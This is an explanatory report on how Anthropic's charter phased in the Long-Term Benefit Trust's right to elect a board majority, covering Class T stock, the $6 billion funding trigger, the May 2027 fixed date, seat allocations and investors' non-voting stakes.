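# The phased schedule for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to elect a majority of the board

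## The Trust, its Class T stock and the board it helps to elect

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees, none with a financial interest in the AI company Anthropic, that elects part of Anthropic's board of directors. It does so through Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. At first, in 2023, the stock allowed it to elect one of five directors. Anthropic's charter set a schedule, based on dates and the amount of money the company had raised, for increasing that number to two and then three, a majority. Until the Trust could elect a majority, the founders and the outside investors Anthropic relied on for capital would continue to choose most of the board.

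### Directors, stockholders and the charter

A corporation's board of directors picks the chief executive, supervises the leadership team and can replace it. The executives hire and manage everyone else. Directors seldom manage daily operations, but they must approve mergers, new share issues and changes to the charter. Whoever picks the directors therefore has indirect power over the company.

In the account of the Trust it published in September 2023, Anthropic argued that the main mechanisms of accountability all push company directors towards the stockholders' financial interest. Stockholders usually elect directors, can remove them and can sue those who breach their duties, and companies often pay directors in stock. Customers and the general public have no comparable influence over directors. Anthropic took no position in the long legal debate over whether directors may favour those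 groups anyway.

Stockholders do not all have to vote together, though. A corporation files a charter, formally called a certificate of incorporation, with the state, and this document sets the rights of each kind of share. Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies are incorporated, allows a charter to divide shares into classes and reserve board seats for a class. If one of five seats is reserved for a class, only the holders of that class vote on it, even if someone else owns every other share in the company.

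Startups routinely issue classes of stock with different rights. Founders and employees hold common stock, while investors in funding rounds buy preferred stock, which typically entitles them to be paid before common stockholders if the company is sold and often comes with a board seat. Anthropic used the same approach to give rights to the Trust, which had invested no money and did not stand to profit.

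### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Before the Trust existed, Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), an unusual corporate form that Delaware created in 2013. According to a September 2026 explainer by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, a PBC's directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity". The 2021 charter was worded more loosely. Willison (2026), a software developer who examined the successive versions, found that it committed the company to advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

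The law requires directors to balance three interests but leaves the result to them. A PBC board acts lawfully if it holds back a profitable model because the model looks dangerous, and very probably also if it weighs the same danger and releases the model. CNA reported that, according to Anthropic's listing documents, directors are safe from liability if their decisions are informed, disinterested and take account of all three interests. A PBC must report on its mission at least once every two years, but no law requires an independent audit of the report. Stockholders can sue over neglect of the mission if, alone or as a group, they own at least 2% of the stock or stock worth at least $2 million. Courts have decided very few cases, so lawyers' interpretations of the law are partly guesses.

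A charter can require more than the statute does. According to CNA, OpenAI's October 2025 charter requires the board to consider only the mission, not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic approached the problem differently, by changing who elects the directors.

Anthropic's reasoning was based on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who took no part in it, such as pollution from a factory or the risk that a failing bank poses to the financial system. The general public cannot bargain over price and terms as customers and suppliers can, and Anthropic expected standard corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grew. The company believed that AI might produce larger externalities than anything before, both good and bad, while laws and norms lagged behind. PBC status allowed its directors to consider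 these effects but gave no one except stockholders a way to make them do so.

### From committee to trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the investment documents for its Series A round that year provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect directors and was due to elect the first in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for suitable people and for weaknesses in the legal design, and it replaced the planned committee with a trust. John Morley of Yale Law School worked on the design with David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers from Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman also advised.

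The new structure took effect at the close of Series C, the May 2023 round that raised $450 million from investors including Google and Salesforce. Anthropic amended its charter, created Class T stock and issued all of it to the Trust. The same changes gave the Trust its first director and created a board seat for Series C and later investors. The Trust should not have surprised investors, since some version of it had appeared in the company's investment documents from the Series A onward.

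When Anthropic published the details in September 2023, it called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet offering the structure as an example for others to copy. It expected the trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy and to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, or secure them against foreign states, despite pressure to be first to market. The known rights of Class T stock, however, are the same in a crisis as at any other time.

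### The trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware permits for the pursuit of an aim. Unlike an ordinary trust, in which a trustee holds property for particular beneficiaries, it has no beneficiaries who can go to court if a trustee misbehaves. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, write that its aim mirrors Anthropic's own. The trustees must use their powers so that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with regard for the people it affects. Their role is therefore broader than pressing for safety, and a trustee who thought stockholders' returns counted for nothing would be at odds with the Trust's purpose.

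Because the Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to enforce its terms. The Trust Agreement, the unpublished contract that governs the Trust, gives this power to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient stake for a sufficient time. Morley and colleagues don't specify the size of the stake or the length of time. Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the charter from Delaware in June 2024 and wrote about it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, at first suspected that stockholders could use the clause to subvert the Trust. He later became less suspicious, and in a comment under the forum copy of the article he reported advice from an independent person that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its rules. He had not verified this, but it fits what Morley and colleagues wrote, since they cite the state's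 purpose-trust statute as the basis for the clause.

The design calls for five voting trustees. Alongside them stands an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties serve to keep the arrangement under Delaware's courts and law. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviewing:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
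- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who took the chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity with ties to the effective altruism movement

Trustees serve one-year terms, which are short so that they regularly have to justify themselves to their colleagues. After the first group, the trustees themselves elect their successors, an arrangement Morley and colleagues compare to the board of a nonprofit hospital. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but do not need their agreement.

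Anthropic chose the first trustees and the trustees choose their successors, so the public, whose interests they are supposed to weigh, has no part in the selection. Anthropic's influence over the membership should weaken as the original trustees leave, provided they are replaced promptly. At first they were not. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and Stein-Perlman complained in mid-2024 that the Trust had replaced neither. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Shah was still chair in October 2026. Anthropic's stock market prospectus still gave five as the intended number of trustees.

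To judge directors, trustees need to know what happens inside the company. A separate agreement between them and Anthropic lets them ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, a power that Morley and colleagues call broad. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, among them protecting confidential customer information and avoiding effort or expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit to the Trust. Anthropic holds the documents, and in a dispute much would depend on how it interpreted these exceptions.

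### The rights that Class T stock carries

The Trust's formal power over the board comes from its Class T shares. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the Trust had 1,000 of these shares until a charter amendment merged them into one in September 2026. The merger did not materially change the Trust's power, because the rights belong to the class and the Trust holds all of it.

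The Trust alone votes on the seats that the charter assigns to Class T stock, and other stockholders do not confirm its choices. The charter also refers to a Voting Agreement, and loops infers from the wording that the Trust is a party to it. Voting agreements in private companies commonly oblige the signatories to vote for particular nominees, or for candidates who meet stated conditions. This one was still unpublished when loops wrote in early October 2026, and loops raised the possibility that it binds the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. No evidence has come out that the agreement restricts the Trust.

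Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes the Trust as generally able to elect and remove the "Class T directors". The power to remove directors lets the Trust keep its influence over them after they are elected. Without it, the Trust would have to wait for a director's term to end before correcting a mistake, and a director who did not want to serve again could ignore the Trust entirely.

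Anthropic must notify the Trust before it takes certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Anthropic calls the clauses requiring this notice "protective provisions". In venture finance, that phrase usually means that the company needs the preferred stockholders' consent to take specified actions. For the Trust, Anthropic and its lawyers describe only a right to advance notice.

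AI Lab Watch found a clause in Anthropic's charter that, starting in July 2024, gives the Trust five calendar days to intervene before Anthropic sells or transfers stock with 50% or more of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold but admitted that he did not know what drawbacks so low a threshold would have for the company. According to loops, the 2026 version also requires notice of the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. loops presumes that the purpose is to let the Trust act through its directors.

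If that is the purpose, the value of a warning depends on how many directors the Trust has. A board majority can stop a sale within five days, but a single director out of five can only argue and vote against it.

### The rights that it lacks

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described the financial claim of Class T stock as very small, and by the time of the 2026 registration statement the stock had no economic rights. By design, the Trust does not profit when Anthropic ships a model early or sells itself at a high price. But with no income from its shares, the Trust depends somewhat on Anthropic for resources as well as for information.

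The Class T stock also has no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, including proposals and the election of directors to the remaining seats. From the listing onward, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

The Trust also has no direct power over management. In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported an Anthropic spokesperson's assurance that the Trust could not remove Anthropic's chief executive, president or any other employee, even once it had appointed three of the five directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* came to the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus.

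The assurance is accurate but narrower than it seems. Trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive, but the board can, and the Trust elects directors to the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see an episode like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic.

### Choosing directors and instructing them

Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, whoever elected them, so a director elected by the Trust is not its delegate. At a public benefit corporation, every director must also balance profit, the interests of affected people and the company's mission. The trustees have no vote on the board and cannot overrule its decisions. If they want a model held back but a Trust-elected director honestly concludes that Anthropic should release it, the director must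 vote for release. Likewise, a director elected by investors may not simply vote for the investors' interests and leave the public benefit to the Trust-elected directors.

The Standard reported that, according to the 2026 filing, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if the Class T stock passed to a holder with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. This obligation applies to directors regardless of who elects them.

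All directors have the same duties, but it still matters who elects them, because the duty to balance leaves a great deal of discretion. Two conscientious people, one from a venture capital firm and one from global health, can reach different decisions about the same risk, and a court would probably leave both decisions alone. The Trust can look for people whose judgement it expects to share, and it can talk to them once they are in office. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions, drawing on the trustees' expertise, and wanted a majority of directors to end up accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders. TheWrap wrote that directors have responsibilities to shareholders but will not easily forget who nominated them and why.

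The trustees can back up the conversation with their power to remove directors, but removing a director doesn't reverse past decisions. If the trustees learn of a model release only after the vote, they can punish a director but can't recall the model. Removal works best as a threat, and it can influence only the directors whom the Trust elected. While the Trust had one of the five board seats, the threat could influence only one vote.

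## The time and funding milestones

In 2023, Morley and colleagues outlined the Trust's steps from one seat to three but gave no dates or sums. Those are in Article VIII of the charter, which covers the board's composition.

### One seat, then two, then three

The first seat came with the Class T stock in May 2023. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned any further condition, although, according to AI Lab Watch, the plan was for the Trust to elect its first director that September.

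The right to a second seat followed in July 2024, and the right to a third in November. Both months come from TIME, which reviewed a copy of the charter in May 2024 and interviewed Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel. TIME reported that the increases were in line with fundraising milestones the company had already passed.

| Seats the Trust could fill | Trigger | When the right began |
|---|---|---|
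| One of five | Creation of Class T stock | 2023 |
| Two of five | A funding milestone, already passed by May 2024 | July 2024 |
| Three of five | $6 billion raised plus eight months, or 24 May 2027 if earlier | November 2024 |

The trigger for the second seat is the least documented part of the schedule. TIME and AI Lab Watch both give the month, July 2024, but neither quotes the clause. The charter may have set a shorter wait after the $6 billion milestone used for the third seat, or a lower sum with its own wait. If that wait was also eight months, the company would have reached the lower sum in November 2023. TIME's plural "milestones" slightly favours a separate sum. The Trust's right to advance warning of a sale also began that July, so the charter seems to have tied more than a board seat to the date.

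These steps gave the Trust the right to fill seats. If the trustees left a seat empty, they still gained the right to fill the next one on schedule. They filled the seats much later than they could have, and Trust-elected directors became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time.

### The Final Phase-In Date

The charter's term for the day of the last step is the Final Phase-In Date. A commenter quoted the definition under the forum copy of AI Lab Watch's article. It is the earlier of two dates:

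- the close of business on 24 May 2027
- eight months after the board determines that Anthropic "has achieved $6 billion in Total Funds Raised"

If D is the day of the board's determination, then:

Final Phase-In Date = the earlier of (24 May 2027) and (D + 8 months)

Because the rule takes the earlier date, fundraising could bring the Trust's majority forward but not delay it. A funding determination made after 24 September 2026 would have made no difference, because eight months from then falls after the deadline. Even if Anthropic had raised the whole $6 billion on the day the Series C closed, the Trust would have waited until January 2024 for its majority.

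One year after the Final Phase-In Date, the charter also raises the share of stockholder votes needed to change the Trust's rights. Moving that date up from May 2027 to November 2024 therefore moved the increase up from May 2028 to November 2025.

### Counting the four years

In its September 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic wrote that the Trust would "in any event" elect a majority of the board "within 4 years". It did not mention 24 May 2027, and four years counted from publication would end in September 2027.

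The four years run from the May 2023 charter amendment, which Anthropic describes in the preceding sentence, so they end in May 2027, the date in the charter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from before the charter's details were widely known, dates the majority to "by 2027", which fits either count.

The four months would matter mainly to someone checking in the summer of 2027 whether Anthropic had kept its word, because on the mistaken count the company would still have had time left. The two texts also differ slightly in substance. Anthropic wrote that the Trust "will elect" a majority, whereas the charter's deadline only gives the Trust the right to do so.

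### From November 2024 back to March

Readers can't work out the month of November 2024 from the definition alone. They also need to know when the board made its determination, and boards don't normally publish such decisions. TIME could ask the general counsel. AI Lab Watch gives the same two months but introduces them as something "we already knew", so its agreement with TIME is not independent confirmation.

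If the last step fell in November 2024, the board must have made its determination eight months earlier, in March 2024. A separate way to check this timing is to see from the funding record whether Anthropic had raised $6 billion by then.

The commenter who quoted the definition also posted a list of Anthropic's funding, taken from a web search. It includes $4 billion from Amazon up to March 2024 but gives no separate figure for Google. TIME reported in May 2024 that the two companies had together invested some $6 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for Google. The running total then looks like this:

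| When | Investment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million from Jaan Tallinn and others | $0.12 billion |
| 2022 | $580 million from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues | $0.70 billion |
| May 2023 | $450 million from Google, Salesforce and others | $1.15 billion |
| August 2023 | $100 million from two Asian telecoms companies | $1.25 billion |
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion from Amazon | $2.50 billion |
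| Assumed before March 2024 | About $2 billion from Google | $4.50 billion |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion from Amazon | $7.25 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic was about $1.5 billion short of the threshold before Amazon's March payment and well past it afterwards, so it crossed the threshold in March, as the calculation requires.

Google's $2 billion is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from subtracting one figure from another, rounded one, and TIME did not date the payments. Some of it may also overlap with the Series C, in which Google took part, but removing that entire round still leaves $6.8 billion. The result holds if at least about $750 million of Google's money counted by the end of March. TIME also reported that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year before its article. Adding the $704 million from 2021 and 2022 gives $7.7 billion, which roughly matches the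 table's total.

### What counted as funds raised

"Total Funds Raised" is a defined term. Neither AI Lab Watch nor the commenter quotes its definition, but the dates give some information about it.

Israel told TIME that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, and that the Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought, was also non-voting. Roughly nine-tenths of the money in the table therefore gave investors no vote in electing directors. Total Funds Raised must have included non-voting investment, because if the charter had counted only money paid for voting stock, the total in March 2024 would have been below $0.7 billion and the Trust could not have gained its third seat that November.

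Amazon's investment took total funding past $6 billion, but Amazon had no vote on directors, so it was the voting stockholders who gave up the power to elect a majority of the board.

The dates are less helpful for working out when money counted toward the funding total. Large investors often commit a sum and pay it in instalments, so the total would rise sooner if the charter counted commitments rather than payments. It is also unclear when debt would count. Anthropic later raised large sums through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and a narrow definition might have excluded them until they converted. By then the question no longer mattered for the Trust, because the last step had already taken effect.

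### If Anthropic had never reached $6 billion

If fundraising had stopped in August 2023, with the total at about $1.25 billion, the board would have had no determination to make and only the fixed date would have applied. The Trust would have had a minority of the seats until the close of business on 24 May 2027, and the right to elect a majority from then on, regardless of the company's condition.

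The value of that right would have depended on why the funding stopped, and one possible reason is that Anthropic was failing. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe what can happen to a startup that does not grow as planned. It may have to sell shares at a lower price than before (a down round), and to attract buyers it may have to convert earlier investors' preferred shares into common stock or accept a new board controlled by the new investors. An investor rescuing Anthropic in 2026 would have known that a Trust majority was months away and could have made its removal a condition of the investment. Stockholders had ways to amend the Trust's rights, so the deadline was secure only as long as enough of them chose not to change it.

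Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, raised a related worry with TIME. He asked what would happen when Anthropic ran out of money and needed more to keep up with the large technology companies. Its directors might then feel they had to accept a partnership with one of those companies, or some other unwelcome condition, for Anthropic to survive.

Anthropic might also have stopped raising money because it was doing well. A company that earns enough from customers can build powerful models without selling more shares, so its Total Funds Raised would stop growing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that the company would have to raise more but could compete with richer rivals because it did more with less. If Anthropic had become efficient enough to stop raising money, a rule based on funding alone would have kept the Trust in the minority, but the fixed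 date prevented this.

If the rule had depended on the date alone, the Trust would have waited until May 2027 for its third seat, two and a half years longer than it did.

### The board's determination

Passing $6 billion did not change anything by itself. The commenter who posted the funding list reasoned that the Trust probably had three directors already because Anthropic had raised more than that amount, but he or she did not account for the determination, the eight months, or the election of the directors.

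Having the board determine the total sets a definite date. Otherwise, the Trust and the stockholders could have disagreed over which payment reached the threshold or whether a loan counted, and until they agreed, nobody would have known who was entitled to elect the third director. The company could also tell a prospective investor exactly when the majority would change.

However, the directors making the determination had an interest in its timing. In March 2024 the Trust had not elected anyone to the board, so directors chosen by others controlled the decision. The definition also sets no deadline for the board to act once the money has arrived. A board that wanted to keep control could have asked for more accounting work or taken a narrow view of what counted, and each month of delay would have put off the Trust's majority by a month.

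The board could have gained at most thirty months by delaying, from November 2024 to May 2027, because the fixed date did not depend on any board decision. The directors also had legal duties to the company, and the trustees could ask for financial information. There is little sign that the board delayed. If the total counted money when it was paid, the board acted in the same month that the company reached the funding milestone. If the total counted commitments, the company may have reached the milestone somewhat earlier, and the board may have taken longer to act than it appears.

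### The eight-month wait

Finding a director for an AI company takes time, and the delay gave the trustees eight months' notice to start looking before they could fill the seat. It also let Anthropic prepare for a change in its board without having to manage it during a funding round.

For eight months after the determination, the Trust still could not elect a majority of the board, and Anthropic could keep raising money under the old arrangement. Voting stockholders gained the most from this delay. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture investors insist on board seats because startups are risky and a seat is one concrete way to reduce the risk.

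According to the commenter's list, Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, including a further $4 billion from Amazon. The earlier total in the table above was $7.25 billion, so Anthropic raised nearly as much during the wait as in its entire history before it. Both totals are rough, and the later one may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Even so, the delay clearly let Anthropic receive several billion dollars before the Trust could choose most of the board.

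Later investors probably did not get a better deal from this. The charter was on file in Delaware, and anyone investing billions would have had lawyers read it. An investor who signed in September 2024 knew that the Trust's third seat was two months away and could factor that into the price. The investors who benefited were those who already held voting stock, because they kept their influence a little longer.

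In return, the Trust got a date that was fixed once the board had made its determination. Anthropic could not postpone the date by raising less money, and a fall in the company's value would not have affected it.

### What a funding total measures

The total amount a company has raised is a fair indicator of its scale, because a company that has raised $6 billion can rent more computing power, hire more people and reach more customers than one that has raised $600 million. Accountants can check the total, and it only goes up, whereas revenue, market value and the number of users can all fall below a threshold after crossing it.

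The funding threshold also looked large when the lawyers drafted it, at more than five times the roughly $1.15 billion Anthropic had raised in total by the close of Series C. The fixed date, four years away, allowed for slow fundraising, but Anthropic reached the threshold in about ten months.

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to the prospectus passage that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than 23 times the funding threshold, and a single round in May 2026 raised almost eleven times the threshold.

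The total also shows how much money investors have at risk. Investors with more to lose usually want more control over the board, but under Anthropic's schedule, the more they invested, the sooner the Trust could choose a majority of its members.

A funding total is a poor guide to dilution, which is the fall in existing owners' percentage of a company when it issues new shares, because dilution also depends on the price of those shares. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation (the company's value including the new money) of $183 billion. The new investors' share was 13/183, or about 7.1%. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised five times as much, $65 billion, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which gave the new investors a slightly smaller share of 65/965, or about 6.7%.

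A threshold in dollars could correspond to a large or tiny share of Anthropic, depending on when investors paid. At the May 2026 price, $6 billion would have bought about 0.6% of the company. Two years earlier, Amazon and Google had invested roughly that amount between them, and each owned less than 15%, according to TIME's source.

Money raised is also different from money spent. According to the same prospectus passage, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That $131.7 billion was more than nine-tenths of everything it had raised, because customers' payments had covered much of its spending. The funding total is therefore a weak guide to how much the company spent on training models, and an even weaker one to what those models could do.

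### No trigger for capability or risk

The Final Phase-In Date does not depend on what Anthropic's models can do. If safety tests in April 2024, a month after the board's determination, had shown that a new model was far more dangerous than expected, the Trust would still have had the right to only one seat until July and two until November. The Trust would also have gained its majority if Anthropic had raised $6 billion for a disappointing model.

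Israel told TIME that time on the market and time for safety testing can conflict. A funding total is only loosely related to how serious that conflict is for a particular model.

A trigger based on capability would have been closer to the risk the Trust was meant to address, but much harder to write. In 2023 the lawyers would have had to define a dangerous capability in terms that still made sense several models later. Anthropic's own staff would probably have run the tests, and the board would have had to judge the results knowing that a positive finding would end its existing majority's right to choose most of the directors. Investors could not have estimated when the change would come. With a sum of money and a date, the board had much less to interpret, and investors knew the latest day the Trust would gain its right to a majority.

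## The seats kept by preferred and common holders

While the board had five seats, each seat the Trust gained came from another group. The investors from Anthropic's first funding round lost a seat in July 2024, and the founders apparently lost one that November. The schedule did not affect the seat that investors received in 2023, when the Trust received its first.

### Who could elect each director

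Article VIII(B) of the charter divides the board among classes of stockholders. According to AI Lab Watch, the two seats that the Trust could not fill after November 2024 belonged to the "Electing Preferred Holders" and the holders of "Voting Common Stock". Stein-Perlman did not know who these people were. They were broadly the investors with voting shares, and the founders and employees.

The earlier steps must be inferred from who served on the board. In 2023 Yasmin Razavi represented the Series C investors, Luke Muehlhauser the Series A investors, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, the common stockholders. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was also a director, and the fifth seat belonged to the Trust.

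| Period | Trust | Voting preferred holders | Common holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to July 2024 (five seats) | 1 | 2 (one for Series A, one for Series C and later rounds) | 2 (one unconfirmed) |
| July to November 2024 (five seats) | 2 | 1 (unconfirmed) | 2 (one unconfirmed) |
| From November 2024 (five seats) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| By May 2026 (seven seats) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers show how many directors each group has the right to elect, not how many are in office. The November 2024 figures come from AI Lab Watch's reading of the charter. The figures for the seven-seat board come from loops, who described it in October 2026.

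The unconfirmed common seat is Dario Amodei's. Startups often reserve a board seat for the chief executive, and he may have held that kind of seat in 2023 rather than one that common stockholders filled. The table lists it as a common seat because common stockholders had elected him by 2026.

### The seats that passed to the Trust

Muehlhauser's seat was probably the one the Trust gained in July 2024. He had left by the middle of that year, and Stein-Perlman complained in a comment under the forum copy of his own article that the Trust had not yet elected anyone "to fill Luke's seat". The complaint makes sense only if the seat was now the Trust's to fill. The Series A investors therefore lost their own director, although they kept a separate vote on changes to the Trust's rights.

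The Trust's third seat, which passed to it in November, must have been one of the two that the Amodeis occupied. Razavi's seat stayed with the preferred holders, the Trust already had two seats, and the charter left only one for the common holders.

Neither of the Amodeis left the board. A new right to elect a director does not automatically remove the person in the seat, because under Delaware law directors normally stay in office until they resign, are removed or have a successor. The Trust could also have elected one of the Amodeis, but this is unlikely. With two other Trust-elected directors, that would have created a Trust-elected majority on a five-seat board, and Anthropic announced such a majority only when Vas Narasimhan joined a larger board.

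So the founders probably kept a seat they no longer had a right to. To use its full entitlement, the Trust would have had to replace Anthropic's chief executive or president on the board, an awkward first move for trustees who depend on the company's cooperation. There is no public evidence that they considered it.

### The investor seat created at Series C

Anthropic gave Series C and later investors a seat because it wanted their views to be "directly represented on the board into the future".

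Series A investors already had a director, but the schedule was about to give their seat to the Trust. Without the new seat, the phase-in would probably have left Anthropic's investors with no director of their own. A guaranteed seat was also a modest thing for the Series C investors to ask for, since the company was also promising the Trust a future majority.

Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, held the seat in 2023 and still held it in October 2026. Her position under the charter is Electing Preferred Director, which for a time also carried a special approval right over matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement.

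Each new funding round could add investors entitled to vote on her seat, but it created no new seats. Investors who bought voting preferred stock in the May 2026 round shared one director with everyone who had bought it since Series C.

It is hard to tell who controlled the seat. Stein-Perlman tried to work out from public information how many votes each investor held, but gave up, partly because only some Series C shares carried a vote and he could not tell which investors held them. A large holder of voting shares might have been able to choose the director almost alone, or the votes might have been spread across dozens of funds.

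The unpublished Voting Agreement may settle the question. loops notes that the agreement defines "Electing Preferred Director", and it may oblige investors to vote for a particular firm's nominee. If investors had to vote for Spark's nominee, that would explain why Spark's partner kept the seat after later investors put in far more money.

### The common seats

Founders and employees held a large share of the votes for the common seats because outside investors mostly bought preferred stock. Investors can usually convert their preferred shares into common shares, but until they do, those shares do not count in a vote reserved for common holders.

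The founders could hold a small minority of the whole company but still be a large bloc among its common holders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on the amended prospectus, lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven co-founders on 30 September 2026, or about 1.7 billion in total, including certain stock options. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% of the company, so seven nearly equal stakes come to roughly 14%.

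The Amodeis held about 29% of the founders' shares, so they could not have filled the common seats by themselves if the other five founders had voted against them. Employees also held common stock, but it is unclear how much. Options carry no vote until their owners exercise them, and the charter's phrase "Voting Common Stock" implies that some common shares had no vote. Both facts would have given the founders more voting power relative to the employees, but they don't show that the founders had a majority of the common vote.

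Founders' shares do not seem to have carried extra votes in these years. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing to give them extra votes, and described this as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Before the listing, a reserved class vote already partly insulated the founders by protecting their seats however many preferred shares the company sold.

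### From five seats to seven

By October 2026 the board had seven authorised seats. loops lists Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan in three of the Trust's four seats, with the fourth vacant. It lists both Amodeis in the two common seats and Razavi in the preferred seat. The Trust and the common holders had each gained a seat, and the preferred holders had gained none.

Neither loops nor Anthropic gives a date for the enlargement, but the board's membership narrows it down. Jay Kreps, the Trust's first director, resigned in May 2026. If he had left before Narasimhan joined, the board would have had three Trust-elected directors and three others, not the majority Anthropic announced. Narasimhan must therefore have joined while Kreps was still serving. The board then had four Trust-elected directors plus the two Amodeis and Razavi, so it needed seven seats by that May.

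The board was probably enlarged between March 2025 and May 2026, though the earlier date is less certain. People who discussed the March 2025 version of the charter still wrote of three Trust-elected directors, which suggests that the board then had five seats.

Anthropic almost certainly made the change by amending the charter. The charter determines which stockholders fill which seats, so the directors could not have added two members by board vote alone. The September 2026 amendment that loops describes came too late to have made this change. Whether the trustees formally consented to the enlargement is unknown.

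| Holders | Share of five seats | Share of seven seats |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 60% | 57% |
| Common | 20% | 29% |
| Voting preferred | 20% | 14% |

The common holders gained the most. They recovered the seat they had apparently lost in November 2024, and both Amodeis could now sit on the board without taking a seat the Trust was entitled to fill. On a five-seat board, a third Trust-elected director would have had to replace one of them. The Trust could have its majority on a seven-seat board without anyone leaving. This may have been the reason for the change, but Anthropic has not explained it.

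The Trust's majority was still a single seat, at four to three instead of three to two. The other directors could still win a vote if one Trust-elected director joined them, and one vacancy could still produce a tie. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. After Kreps left, Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a three-to-three vote.

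### Billions of dollars without a vote

Amazon and Google held large stakes without voting rights. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which reviews mergers, examined both relationships in 2024. Its published decisions give the most detailed account of what the two companies received.

Amazon lent Anthropic its first $4 billion through convertible notes. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), these could convert only into non-voting shares. The notes grew to $8.0 billion by 2025, and capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, from Amazon's 2026 quarterly report, that they were converting into non-voting preferred stock. Amazon invested another $5 billion in the May 2026 round, part of the $15 billion that MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* attributed to earlier commitments by large cloud companies.

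Google began investing earlier, receiving a 10% stake for $300 million in late 2022 and agreeing in 2023 to invest up to $2 billion more, according to Jackson (2024) in *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a mix of non-voting shares and notes convertible into more non-voting shares. Google had no right to a board seat, and Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked at Google or ever had.

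Both companies stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose, but their billions did not strengthen the investors' side of the board.

Non-voting stock suited both sides to some extent. Anthropic could raise money from Amazon and Google, which sell competing AI models, without letting them choose its directors. The two companies' stakes were easier to defend to competition regulators, because votes and board seats are among the first things regulators look for.

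After the listing, strategic partners were to hold Class N shares, which NDTV Profit describes as having no general vote except where the law requires one. These shares generally convert into ordinary Class A shares, with one vote each, when the holder transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer. A buyer of Amazon's shares could therefore gain votes that Amazon could not use itself.

### The influence that remained

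Amazon and Google both had contractual access to Anthropic's management. Amazon could consult and advise management on significant business issues and raise concerns about them. Google had similar consultation rights under a side letter, a private contract alongside the main investment documents. The letter dated from October 2022, and the parties last revised it in August 2024. The CMA blanked out the specific issues in both published decisions.

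A right to be consulted is much weaker than a veto, but it lets an investor give its views before the company decides. In Google's case, the CMA accepted that such rights could in principle give an investor influence. But it found that other Anthropic investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things, and it saw no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy.

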